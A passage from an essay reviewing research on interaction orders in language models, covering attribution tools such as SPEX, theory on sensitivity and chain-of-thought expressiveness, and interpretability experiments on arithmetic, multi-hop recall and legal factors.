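Both methods are more likely to find low orders than high ones. Most terms that Kang and colleagues had seen were below order five, so they set the error-correcting code to a strength of five, which roughly limits the order it can find. ProxySPEX has trouble with large groups whose smaller parts have no effect, and its trees did poorly in a simulation with isolated groups of five. The lists these tools produce are therefore short and low-order partly because of how the tools search.

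### What orders the independent tools find

Kang and colleagues provide better evidence in a comparison they made to test SPEX. For shorter inputs, they also fitted the scores with every interaction up to a fixed order, and checked how well each fit predicted the scores of randomly masked prompts. The table gives the R² of each fit.

| Task and input length | Order 1 only | Up to order 2 | Up to order 3 | Up to order 4 | SPEX |
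|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | | | 0.93 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | | | 0.57 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | | | 0.58 |

Kang and colleagues masked whole sentences in HotpotQA, whose questions require information from several Wikipedia articles. They masked words in DROP, where answering questions about a passage involves counting, adding or sorting. A 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 answered both kinds of question. The blanks mark combinations that would have taken too long to compute.

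Single words account for most of the variation in the short film reviews, so a plain weighted sum does well. On the shorter HotpotQA questions, single sentences account for 38%, and pairs, triples and groups of four add another 46 percentage points. The model's answers to these questions therefore depend heavily on combinations of sentences, mostly small ones.

Some of this contrast may come from the setup, since a smaller model, DistilBERT, classified the film reviews, and its output was scored on a different scale. Within HotpotQA, however, the model and scale are the same in every column, and combinations clearly matter.

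For DROP, SPEX leaves 42% of the variation unexplained on passages of 32 to 63 words, and between a third and about half on longer ones. The unexplained variation could contain high-order interactions, many small low-order ones, or irregular responses to masking, so it is too early to call the model's behaviour on DROP low-order.

Human annotators also marked the sentences needed to answer each HotpotQA question. No question in the test needed more than three. To compare the interactions with these annotations, Kang and colleagues took the ten strongest interactions for each question, calculated the proportion of marked sentences in each, and averaged the results. SPEX matched the annotations better than two established methods at every number of model runs they tried. They give the rates only in a chart.

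In one input of 128 sentences, the strongest third-order interaction consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. An interaction receives the maximum score if it contains even one marked sentence, so a high average score shows that the model used relevant evidence, but not that it combined several pieces of it.

These questions also help check the legal study's reasoning. Suppose one article names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace. To learn where the film's director was born, a reader has to find the name and then look up the birthplace. The answer takes two steps but depends on only two sentences, and a reader who works through both steps correctly would have interactions of order one and two.

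A shortcut can have a higher order than that. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, a changed version of the trolley problem. In the original moral dilemma, pulling a lever diverts a trolley from five people on the track. In their version, the trolley is already heading away from the five people, so there is no need to pull the lever. The model gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time.

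SPEX found a fourth-order interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both mentions of "trolley" that pushed the model towards that answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle. If so, it relied on a familiar pattern of four words when it should have noticed the changed facts.

### Whether low orders can be both reliable and a sign of missing reasoning

Members of the Shanghai group now interpret low orders in two ways. In the legal study, they take low orders as a sign that a model guesses from a few phrases. In the work on sharing and fine-tuning, they treat low-order interactions as desirable, and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues call those that remain after fine-tuning the "backbone" of token prediction.

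The two interpretations are partly compatible because they concern different qualities of an interaction. The later studies test whether an interaction recurs in another model, after training on other data, or in another template. The legal study examines whether the facts in an interaction justify the answer. Finding the same interaction in more models does not show that it justifies the answer, because language models learn from similar collections of text and may well pick up the same misleading associations.

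In the assault case, for example, the phrase about Charlie's death lowered both legal models' scores for Andy's correct charge. This first-order effect would therefore count as shared, although the annotators marked the phrase as forbidden. If they were right, models can share a low-order interaction that is a bad reason for their predictions.

The interpretations of high-order interactions are harder to reconcile. The legal study treats a shortage of them as a sign that models don't weigh the whole case. But most of the high-order interactions that the other researchers found were specific to one model, cancelled each other out, or changed with the template. A model with more interactions like these would probably be worse at legal reasoning.

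The legal argument therefore needs a narrower claim, that models lack stable interactions among the particular facts that must be combined. A possible example is the question about eggs, where the model responded consistently to "lay" and "eggs" but not to the group that included "NOT" and "dogs". Such a weakness would be a real failure of reasoning, and it would fit the finding that simple associations are the most reliable part of what models learn.

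An order distribution can't establish this narrower claim, because it adds up all interactions of the same size, regardless of which facts they involve. Researchers would have to start from cases with a known rule, such as the three-part burglary charge. They could then check whether the interaction among the three elements appears in several models and remains when the wording changes, and whether the models in which it remains are better at judging new cases.

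## What theory says about one forward pass and about written steps

In most of the networks that researchers have measured, single phrases and small groups of phrases account for most of the effect. Theorists can partly explain this for a single forward pass, but much of their explanation no longer holds once a model can write down intermediate results.

Some of the theorems are about what a transformer can express, and others are about what it can learn. A transformer can express a function if some setting of its weights computes it. It can learn the function if training, which starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps, finds such a setting. Training may never find one, even if it exists, when getting part of the solution right doesn't reduce the error.

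### Why a single pass favours low sensitivity

Suppose ten people walk past a lamp that is off, and each of them either presses the switch or doesn't. The lamp ends up on if an odd number of people pressed, so this is a parity rule. Its sensitivity is ten, because changing any one person's choice changes the result, whatever the others do.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use this definition for a function f whose n inputs are each +1 or −1:

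$$s(x,f)=\frac14\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|f(x)-f(x^{\oplus i})\right|^2$$

Here x^{⊕i} is the input x with its i-th entry flipped. If f also outputs only +1 or −1, s(x, f) is the number of entries that would change the output if flipped one at a time. The average sensitivity, as_n(f), is the mean of s(x, f) over all 2^n inputs. The table compares average sensitivity with AND interactions for rules about ten facts.

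| A guilty verdict requires | AND interactions | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| all ten facts | order ten only | 0.02 |
| one particular fact | order one only | 1 |
| at least six facts | orders six to ten | 2.46 |
| an odd number of facts | every order | 10 |

The rule that needs all ten facts has the highest possible AND order but almost no average sensitivity, because in a random case several facts are missing and adding one doesn't change the verdict. For a function with outputs of +1 and −1, average sensitivity equals the average order of the Fourier terms, weighted by their squared sizes. A theory of sensitivity can therefore help explain low Fourier orders, but it doesn't predict that a transformer will avoid a rule that needs every fact.

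Attention moves information between positions in a transformer by giving each position a weighted average of vectors from other positions. In an average over n positions, a single input contributes only about 1/n unless the layer gives it more weight. A layer can do this for a few inputs, which is why transformers easily learn rules about one or two inputs. Parity is harder because each of the n inputs must be able to reverse the answer despite its small contribution.

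A transformer can amplify small contributions with large weights or with layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard spread. If the entries are nearly equal, the rescaling divides by a tiny number and magnifies their differences. Hahn and Rofin prove that computing a sensitive function requires large weights or strong magnification, and that for parity this requirement grows with input length.

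This makes the solution fragile. Let D be the average squared change in the output when somebody shifts all the weights by a small random amount of total size ρ. For a transformer with L layers, vectors of size d and outputs of +1 and −1, Hahn and Rofin prove that

$$\lim_{\rho\to 0}\ \liminf_{n\to\infty} D_{\rho,n}\ \ge\ \liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{as_n(f)}{n}-L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}$$

The last term is negligible when d is large. For parity, as_n(f)/n is 1, so even a tiny change to the weights will ruin the answers on long enough inputs. Solutions for parity exist, but they are isolated points in weight space that training is unlikely to find. For majority, average sensitivity grows only like √n, so the ratio goes to zero and the theorem does not imply this fragility.

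Hahn and Rofin checked this by training small transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. The solutions for parity became steadily more fragile as the inputs got longer, while those for majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits were far less fragile at every length. In another test, they trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs to a random ten-bit function. The networks filled in the missing outputs with a function less sensitive than the true one. Masking ten phrases of a prompt in every combination also gives 1,024 inputs, so this preference for less sensitive functions exists at the sizes that interaction studies use, at least in small networks that learn a single function.

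The theorem concerns the limit of very long inputs, and it describes how fragile solutions are, not how training proceeds. It also assumes that every position can draw on every other. In language models, each position can draw only on earlier ones, and Hahn and Rofin leave open whether the same limitations apply to such models.

### The globality barrier

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, define breadth by how much of the input somebody would have to see to do slightly better than guessing. The globality degree is the smallest number k for which some set S of k input positions satisfies

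$$I\big(X[S],\hat P_X;\,Y\big)=n^{-O(1)}$$

The left side is the information about the answer Y contained in these k tokens combined with a count of how often each token occurs in the whole input. The right side means that this information may shrink as inputs get longer, but no faster than some power of n.

Suppose a town's 14 bus stops form either one large loop or two separate loops of seven. A shuffled list gives the next stop after each one, and a passenger wants to know whether the bus from the library ever reaches the station. Any six entries look the same under both layouts, so the passenger needs at least seven to get any hint. In the general version, with 2n stops, this minimum number of entries, called the globality degree, is at least n.

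A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn this task when each loop had seven or more stops, even after 100,000 training steps with 512 new examples each. Yet when Abbe and colleagues drew 24 links at random among 24 points, a transformer exceeded 80% accuracy after about 2,000 steps. Their tests suggest it used shortcuts, such as counting each point's links. Networks that can't learn the full route may therefore still learn a heuristic if one works on the data.

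Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to beat guessing on a task if and only if the task's globality degree stays constant as inputs grow. They prove the "only if" direction for a variant of the loop task with either three loops or one, under technical conditions on the network and its training. For other tasks, that direction remains a conjecture supported by experiments.

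The lamp puzzle is not hard in this sense because the token counts are given, and the number of people who pressed the switch determines the answer. It becomes hard if only k of the people, at most half, have a working switch and we aren't told who they are. The globality degree is then k.

Both theories describe networks that start from random weights and learn one task. A language model given a legal case has already trained on an enormous amount of text, including many kinds of worked examples, so neither theory sets a limit on the groups of facts it can combine.

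### A running total for ten bits

Suppose an observer writes down the state of the lamp after each person passes. If the first, third, fourth, seventh, ninth and tenth people press the switch, the log reads on, on, off, on, on, on, off, off, on, off.

Each entry depends on the previous entry and one person's choice. With 1 for "on" and for "pressed", the new entry is a + b − 2ab, where a is the previous entry and b is the choice. This formula has two effects of +1 at order one and one effect of −2 at order two, so no step has an order above two. The final state nevertheless has order ten, because it depends on all ten people and, by the parity formula, the interaction among all ten has an effect of −512.

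Abbe and colleagues show that the globality degree of parity falls to 2 with a running total of this kind, and that of the bus stops falls to 3 if the model writes down each stop as it follows the route. Hahn and Rofin prove a similar result for any process that moves among a fixed set of possible states with each new piece of input. The sensitivity of each written step stays below a constant, however long the whole input is. In their experiment on parity with a running total, fragility was still low at about 300 bits.

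Written steps also reduce the amount of training data that a network needs. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, study parity over k secret bits out of n. They prove that a one-layer transformer can express this function without any written steps. To learn it that way, however, a network with limited size and training memory needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with k. If the examples include the running totals, a number roughly proportional to n is enough. (Both results hold for k slightly smaller than n.)

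Without the running totals, no single bit is correlated with the answer, so nothing in training indicates that the model has found one of the secret bits. Once the previous total is visible, a single bit determines whether the next total differs from it, and training can find that bit. In experiments with 30 bits, the number of examples needed grew exponentially with k, the number of secret bits, without written steps and linearly with them.

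In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) break parity into steps that combine the secret bits in pairs, then combine the pair results, and so on. They prove that a one-layer transformer can learn all these steps in a single weight update if it receives the correct earlier results during training. If it has to build on its own results, it needs log₂ k updates for k secret bits, plus a check that blocks steps based on uninformative earlier ones. They also prove that, without intermediate results, training by gradients, the usual method, needs many more updates when the gradients contain small worst-case errors. This difficulty comes from gradient training, since ordinary algebra can recover the secret bits quickly.

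Kim and Suzuki also trained networks on a task whose answer depends on 32 secret bits out of 64. The network trained only on final answers never did better than a constant guess. The network that was given the correct results of earlier steps solved the task. A third network was corrected on every step but had to work from its own earlier results, including the mistakes, and it also failed.

Abbe and colleagues extend their theorem to show that the barrier remains when a network can write intermediate text but learns only from the final answer. A network that has learned to write useful steps may still fail on longer problems. One that had learned to write routes of 6 steps failed on routes of 12, but succeeded when Abbe and colleagues made each new step depend only on the question and the latest step. With the same change, networks trained on parity of up to 30 bits could handle 50 to 55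 bits.

### What written tokens add to a single pass

A forward pass also has limits that training cannot remove. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys them. If the number of layers is fixed and numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length, a pass can compute only functions in the class TC⁰. These are the functions that a circuit can compute with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length. Each gate can check whether all, any or most of its inputs are true, or negate a single input.

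Parity is in TC⁰, so the running total is not needed to express it and helps only with learning it. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that some other problems are outside TC⁰, such as deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out how much written tokens help:

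| Number of written tokens | What a transformer can express |
|---|---|
| grows with the logarithm of input length | little or nothing more |
| grows in proportion to input length | any process with a fixed set of states, such as the lamp |
| grows as a power of input length | exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

In the proof, each written token records one step of a simple computer, and later passes look up these records to reconstruct the computer's memory. The constructions use idealised attention and a modified normalisation step, and they show only that suitable weights exist. For the first row, Kolaitis and Sengupta report a sharper result: a transformer that writes logarithmically many tokens stays within TC⁰.

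All of this concerns how requirements grow with input length, so it rules out nothing for a case with ten phrases.

### How many written tokens some problems need

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reasoning About Reasoning* that some tasks need long written reasoning because of their breadth, so long reasoning does not by itself show that a task has great serial depth.

They use a simplified model of a transformer from *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025). In this model, the input can be cut in two at any point, and each part goes to a different person. The first person, who can't see the second part, may pass on a note of fixed length. The second person may also look up a fixed number of items in the first part, and must then produce the next token. A note of "odd" or "even" is enough for parity, but majority requires a count, which takes more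 room as the input grows.

Tomlinson and colleagues prove that three problems need a number of written tokens at least proportional to the size of the input:

- majority, or whether a list contains more ones than zeros
- triplet matching, or whether two numbers in a list add up with the last one to a multiple of a given number
- graph reachability, or whether a route leads from one point to another

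The proof uses more possible first parts than possible notes, so two first parts must share a note. It pairs both with a second part for which their right answers differ. The second person has the same information both times, so they give the same answer and are wrong once. Tomlinson and colleagues construct inputs for which this argument still holds as the model writes, until the number of tokens is proportional to the length of the input.

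Majority takes a single gate in the circuits described above, so it has hardly any serial depth, yet it needs many written tokens here. Another problem is to follow a given number of pointers through a list in which each entry points to another. It needs a number of tokens at most proportional to the number of pointers followed, even if the list is much longer. The length of a chain of thought can therefore reflect either breadth or depth.

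The theories also disagree about which rules are hard for one pass, because they assume different bottlenecks in the model. In the note-passing model, parity is easy and majority is hard, even though parity has the highest possible sensitivity and majority's is much lower. Tomlinson and colleagues cite a result for transformers whose attention picks out only one token at a time, in which parity needs a number of written steps proportional to the input length.

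They tested two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on all three problems, at sizes from 5 to 101 with 500 examples of each size. With reasoning switched off, or set to the minimum for Gemini, accuracy soon fell to chance. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect at every setting, and its reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to problem size. Gemini used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the largest majority and triplet problems, but its accuracy on majority still fell to about 75%.

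Proportional growth alone is weak support for the theorem, because a model that habitually goes through a list item by item would show it even if a shorter method existed. A more informative test required GPT-5.2, with its internal reasoning switched off, to write its steps in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On triplets and routes, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy at large sizes, while 200 words gave nearly perfect answers at size 101. On majority, the model often refused to count step by step or skipped to a wrong total, so a short method can exist without a model using it.

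### How to measure orders when a model writes its steps

When a researcher masks phrases in the prompt, the model can either keep its original written steps or write new ones. Let x_T be the prompt with only the phrases in T visible, r a written chain, r_N the chain that the model wrote for the complete prompt, and y the answer. The two main choices are

$$p_{\text{fixed}}(T)=P(y\mid x_T,r_N),\qquad p_{\text{rewritten}}(T)=\sum_r P(r\mid x_T)\,P(y\mid x_T,r)$$

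The second is an average over the new chains. Either probability can then go through the usual conversion to log-odds and the usual split.

Suppose all ten people press the switch, and masking a press means it didn't happen. The score is 1 if the answer is "on". If the first nine log entries stay fixed, the ninth always reads "on", so only the tenth press can affect the answer. The split gives one effect of −1, at order one. If all ten entries stay fixed, the model copies the last one and no press has any effect. If the model writes a new log for each of the 1,024 versions, all 1,023 groups of presses have effects, up to −512 at order ten.

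The original output can also be scored as a whole. Butler and colleagues do this for generated text by measuring how well the model still predicts the output it gave for the full prompt when parts of that prompt are hidden. For the lamp, the score is the sum of the log-probabilities of the ten fixed log entries. If hiding a choice leaves the model at 50% for the matching entry, each visible choice adds 0.69 to the score, regardless of the others.

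| What the researcher scores | Non-zero effects | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| the answer, with all ten entries fixed | 0 | none |
| the answer, with nine entries fixed | 1 | one |
| all ten entries of the fixed log | 10 | one |
| the answer, with a new log for each version | 1,023 | one to ten |

The third row has a total effect of 6.93 at order one, the same as the naive Bayes judge who doubles the odds for each of ten facts. So a method that holds the text fixed could make a step-by-step parity calculation look like a bag-of-words classifier.

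Only the rewritten chain shows the breadth of the whole calculation, and it doesn't show the depth. Combining the choices in pairs would take fewer successive steps than the running log but produce the same last row. To study depth, a researcher could mask the written entries, record which later entries each one affects, and find the longest path through those effects. Its length would give the depth of the written procedure, though the model might do further steps inside each pass.

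Random variation between chains limits which effects an experiment could detect. With 100 chains per version, the standard deviation of an estimated probability can be as high as 0.05. For an interaction of order ten, the split multiplies this by 32, giving up to 1.6, which is more than the whole range of a probability. An experiment with five phrases takes 3,200 chains instead of 102,400 and has a standard deviation of at most 0.28, but it could still detect only strong effects.

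Several studies use methods close to one of these designs, but to find influential passages or separate causal routes rather than to compare interaction orders. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) includes a fixed-chain task called thought attribution, which traces a final response to the question and the thoughts already written. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) divides the prompt, the reasoning and the final answer into segments. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026), much of the useful signal in a given rationale lay in short runs of neighbouring words. A finished chain can have this property even if writing it required many facts, just as the state of the lamp can be read from the last log entry alone.

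In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) look for sentences in a model's reasoning that have an unusually large influence on what follows. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes how to measure this influence by replacing a sentence and letting the model rewrite the rest. It also notes that a deleted idea may reappear later in the chain, which complicates any experiment of this kind. These experiments change sentences in the reasoning, whereas measuring interaction order would require changing groups of phrases in the prompt.

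The closest match is *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024), which separates the direct effect of changing a question, measured with the reasoning held fixed, from the indirect effect that passes through the reasoning. In the lamp example, the tenth press affects the final state directly, while the first press affects it only through the nine log entries and has no effect when those entries are held fixed. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI systems that take a series of actions. In a test chain with known effects, the first action had a total effect of 0.5, and holding later actions fixed would have hidden the half that passed through them.

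For the legal argument, comparing one-word answers with rewritten chains would be most useful on charges that require several elements together. If the joint effect of those elements were missing from both, Chen and colleagues' criticism would also apply to the chains.

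## Experiments inside models: heuristics, hidden steps and written steps

Masking parts of a prompt shows which parts the answer depends on, but not how the network computes the answer from them. To study that, researchers change something inside the network during a forward pass and see whether the answer changes. In activation patching, a common technique, they save the internal values that one component produces for one prompt and insert them while the model processes another. If the answer to the other prompt changes, the component was carrying information that the answer depended on.

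### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) used activation patching in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* to find out how language models solve problems such as "226 − 68 =". They examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, but reported mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which represents each number up to 1,000 as a single token.

Nikankin and colleagues replaced the values of one component at a time with its values from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and found that only part of the network mattered. A few attention heads, the units that move information between positions, copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. The feed-forward parts of the middle and late layers then compute the answer there. When the researchers replaced every component outside this circuit with its average activity over many arithmetic problems, the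 model kept 96% of its score for the correct answer, on a scale where 0 is the score with every component replaced by its average.

About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those layers were enough to solve the problems, and most respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond whenever the first number is even. The answer 158 gets the highest score because many such neurons each raise it slightly. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

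In a test of this idea, turning off all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on problems that fit those neurons' pattern, and by less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, accuracy fell close to zero when 25 neurons whose patterns matched the problem were turned off in each layer.

The named heuristics may explain less than the 96% suggests, because that figure describes the circuit before the researchers sorted its neurons into types. An automatic procedure later assigned 91% of the most important neurons to a type, but a neuron needed only a 60% overlap with a type's pattern, and the researchers had picked the patterns by eye. The number of matching neurons also doesn't predict errors, since problems the model got wrong had more of them on average than problems it got right, although their combined support for the correct answer was slightly weaker on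 the problems it got wrong.

An order distribution could not have shown any of this. The problem consists of two numbers and an operator, so no interaction among them can have an order above three. A model that subtracted column by column, as pupils learn to do, would have the same interactions if it gave the same scores. A heuristic can also have an order above one, since the neuron for results between 150 and 180 has to take both numbers into account.

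Narrow rules can also form a procedure with several stages. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another looks up the sum's last digit, which is 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Combining these results gives 95. Each path relies on memorised patterns, but later stages use the results of earlier ones.

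Both studies concern small sums and models that are now old. Nikankin and colleagues point out that models reading numbers digit by digit might work differently.

### A two-step inference within one forward pass

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the same model completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer, Austin, seems to require working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas. But the model could have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

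Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for parts of the network. It has 30 million components, called features, many of which each respond to one recognisable concept. For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features influence which. In one graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

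The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers tested it by intervening in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left those for naming a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. The researchers then took the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas".

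With California activated, the model named the state's capital rather than, say, Los Angeles. This suggests that a later stage combined the inserted state with the request for a capital, since strong activation alone might have produced something Californian whatever the question. The graph also contains direct links from Dallas to Austin, which form a memorised route, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two routes work side by side.

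As with the question about a film director's birthplace, the model takes two serial steps here, but the interactions have a low order. If a researcher masked "Dallas" and "capital", no interaction could have an order above two, and masking "state" as well would raise the limit only to three. A model that used only the memorised route could have the same interactions, so researchers needed the California swap to find the middle step.

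A medical example is closer to the legal task. Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant, with pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. They asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about, and the model answered "visual disturbances". The facts had activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named, and these had activated features for its other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a bile-duct or gallbladder disorder.

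Pregnancy, followed by blood pressure, contributed by far the most to the preeclampsia features. Both facts are central to the diagnosis, and the model used them to reach an intermediate conclusion. Yet an interaction analysis of this prompt might well find mostly single phrases and a strong pair, which Chen and colleagues would read as a guess from local patterns.

Such traces can show that a mechanism exists in a particular case, but not how common it is. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. Some of those are still unclear. In one, the model read about a man with fatigue and swollen ankles and suggested asking about chest pain, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it was weighing two diagnoses against each other. The graphs also don't explain how information moves between positions.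 *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a way to include this.

### When hidden steps fail

A correct answer to a two-step question is weak evidence of two steps if the start and the end of the chain often occur together in training text. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore exclude questions for which the two might have occurred together. Their example is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" without knowing the year, because texts about her mention the country.

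*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes more strictly controlled experiments, in which researchers trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on made-up facts and asked questions that required combining two facts without writing any steps. The models failed when both facts were made up, but could succeed when one was made up and the other was real. No text could have contained the answers, so the successes are good evidence of hidden reasoning.

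Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, controlled all the training text by training GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with a friend and an enemy. A model could give 97% of single facts correctly and still answer only about 1% of two-step questions, such as when somebody's friend was born. Adding text that combined two facts about some of the people raised accuracy on new questions about those people to as much as 76%. Accuracy did not improve for people who had never appeared in such text, and accuracy on three-step questions stayed at about 1% for everyone. The largest of these models had 774 million parameters, so the exact limits may not apply to modern models.

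One possible cause is that the layers that receive the intermediate result haven't learned to use it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on symbolic facts. By the fifth layer, the model had identified the entity that links the two facts. It then completed the second step only if the second fact had also served as the second step of some training example. Being able to recall the second fact by itself was not enough.

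The reason seems to be that, when the model answers a single-fact question, the lower layers have already found the answer and the upper layers only pass it on. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up that fact, so they can't complete a question that requires looking it up after the lower layers have found another fact. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues made the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four, so that the same layers in effect ran twice, the model could combine all the facts.

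Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, found a related problem in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning can teach a model that a person has become a citizen of Japan, and the model then states this correctly at least 97% of the time. But it often fails when asked who is the head of state of that person's country. The table gives the accuracy on 213 such questions.

| Source of the first fact | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
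|---|---|---|---|
| the model's original knowledge | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Shi's training method | 71% | 62% | 63% |

To locate the failure, Shi recorded the model's representation of the new country in the neutral sentence "This is about Japan". Shi then compared it with the representation at the end of the phrase "the country of citizenship of [this person]".

 

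Ordinary fine-tuning had not brought the two closer together. On fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions, inserting the recorded representation at that point in a middle layer, with no other change, raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 21–28% to about 55%, with smaller gains in the other two models. Inserting an unrelated country's representation gave at most 20% accuracy. The second step therefore largely worked, but fine-tuning had not given it the right country. Masking phrases in the question could show that the answer depends on the person and on "head of state", but not where the reasoning between them fails.

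Models may not resolve the steps of longer chains in order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions with up to four steps that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly, and looked for the earliest layer from which they could decode each entity in the chain. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer became decodable at layer 4.2 on average, before the first linking entity at layer 5.6. They propose that the model recalls many related facts at once and selects among them later. This is a reason not to assume that every correct answer comes from a hidden chain of steps, though the early signal could also be a guess that later layers confirm. Recalling even a single fact may take more than one stage. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) reports that information about the relation a prompt asks for begins to control the output in the middle layers,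 while information about the particular entity does so only in late layers.

Models also seem to manage only a small number of hidden steps. *SanSi* (2026) reports tests on two kinds of computer-generated puzzle in which every item needs a fixed number of dependent steps. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, trained on puzzles of up to eight steps, stayed above 75% accuracy only on those of up to three steps. On one kind of puzzle, a smaller model that runs its layers in repeated rounds reached three steps after one round, six after two and eleven after four.

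These limits give the legal argument some support, because interaction order can rise with the number of reasoning steps. A question that chains four relations usually names all four, so a correct answer may depend on five phrases. If a puzzle states every link in the prompt, a model with only low-order interactions is probably not following the whole chain. Legal cases differ to the extent that the intermediate steps, such as the definition of an offence, come from the model's memory rather than the prompt.

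### Where models represent legal factors

In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) looked for legally significant patterns inside three open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They used CATO, a catalogue of 26 factors that favour one side or the other in trade-secret disputes. For example, one factor is that the company took no security measures, and another is that a competitor could learn the secret by taking the product apart.

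The researchers had a language model write short passages and kept about 7,000 that expressed a factor and 900 that expressed none. For each factor, they trained a simple classifier to detect it from the internal values of the model reading the passage. On new passages, the classifiers detected all 26 factors almost perfectly in all three models. A single well-chosen feature did nearly as well, averaging about 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

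However, a classifier that used only words and pairs of neighbouring words, with no language model, was also almost perfect. Zhang and Ashley acknowledge that the internal values may therefore reflect the wording of the passages rather than their legal meaning. In the smallest model, the best single feature was the same for "a competitor could take the product apart" and "the competitor did so", which the catalogue treats as separate factors.

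The study also contains no interventions, so it shows that the information is present but not whether a model uses it to reach a verdict. Zhang and Ashley suggest suppressing or amplifying the features to find out. They also suggest testing passages in which somebody other than the plaintiff took the security measures, to see whether a model tracks who did what.

The same approach could help with the assault case. If researchers found features that represent Bob's shovel, they could suppress them while the model processes the complete case and see whether its confidence in Andy's charge changes. The prompt would stay natural, unlike one with half its phrases masked, but the intervention might put the network into an unnatural internal state.

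### Changing the written steps

When a model writes out its reasoning, researchers can delete, alter or replace a step and check whether the answer changes, without examining the network's internals. This tests whether later parts of a computation depend on earlier ones, which an order distribution over the prompt can't show.

The results are mixed. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which models disregarded details of their own reasoning, and others in which models learned to write irrelevant reasoning and still answered correctly. When altering a step leaves the answer unchanged, the step had no role in producing the answer only if the model ignored it. The model may instead have corrected the mistake or worked out the result again within a forward pass.

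Other changes to the text do affect the answer. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely a model's internal state at each written token was associated with the correct answer to a mathematics problem. The association jumped at fewer than 5% of the tokens, which often corresponded to words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". Preventing models from writing these words significantly reduced their accuracy, while blocking the same number of random tokens had little effect.

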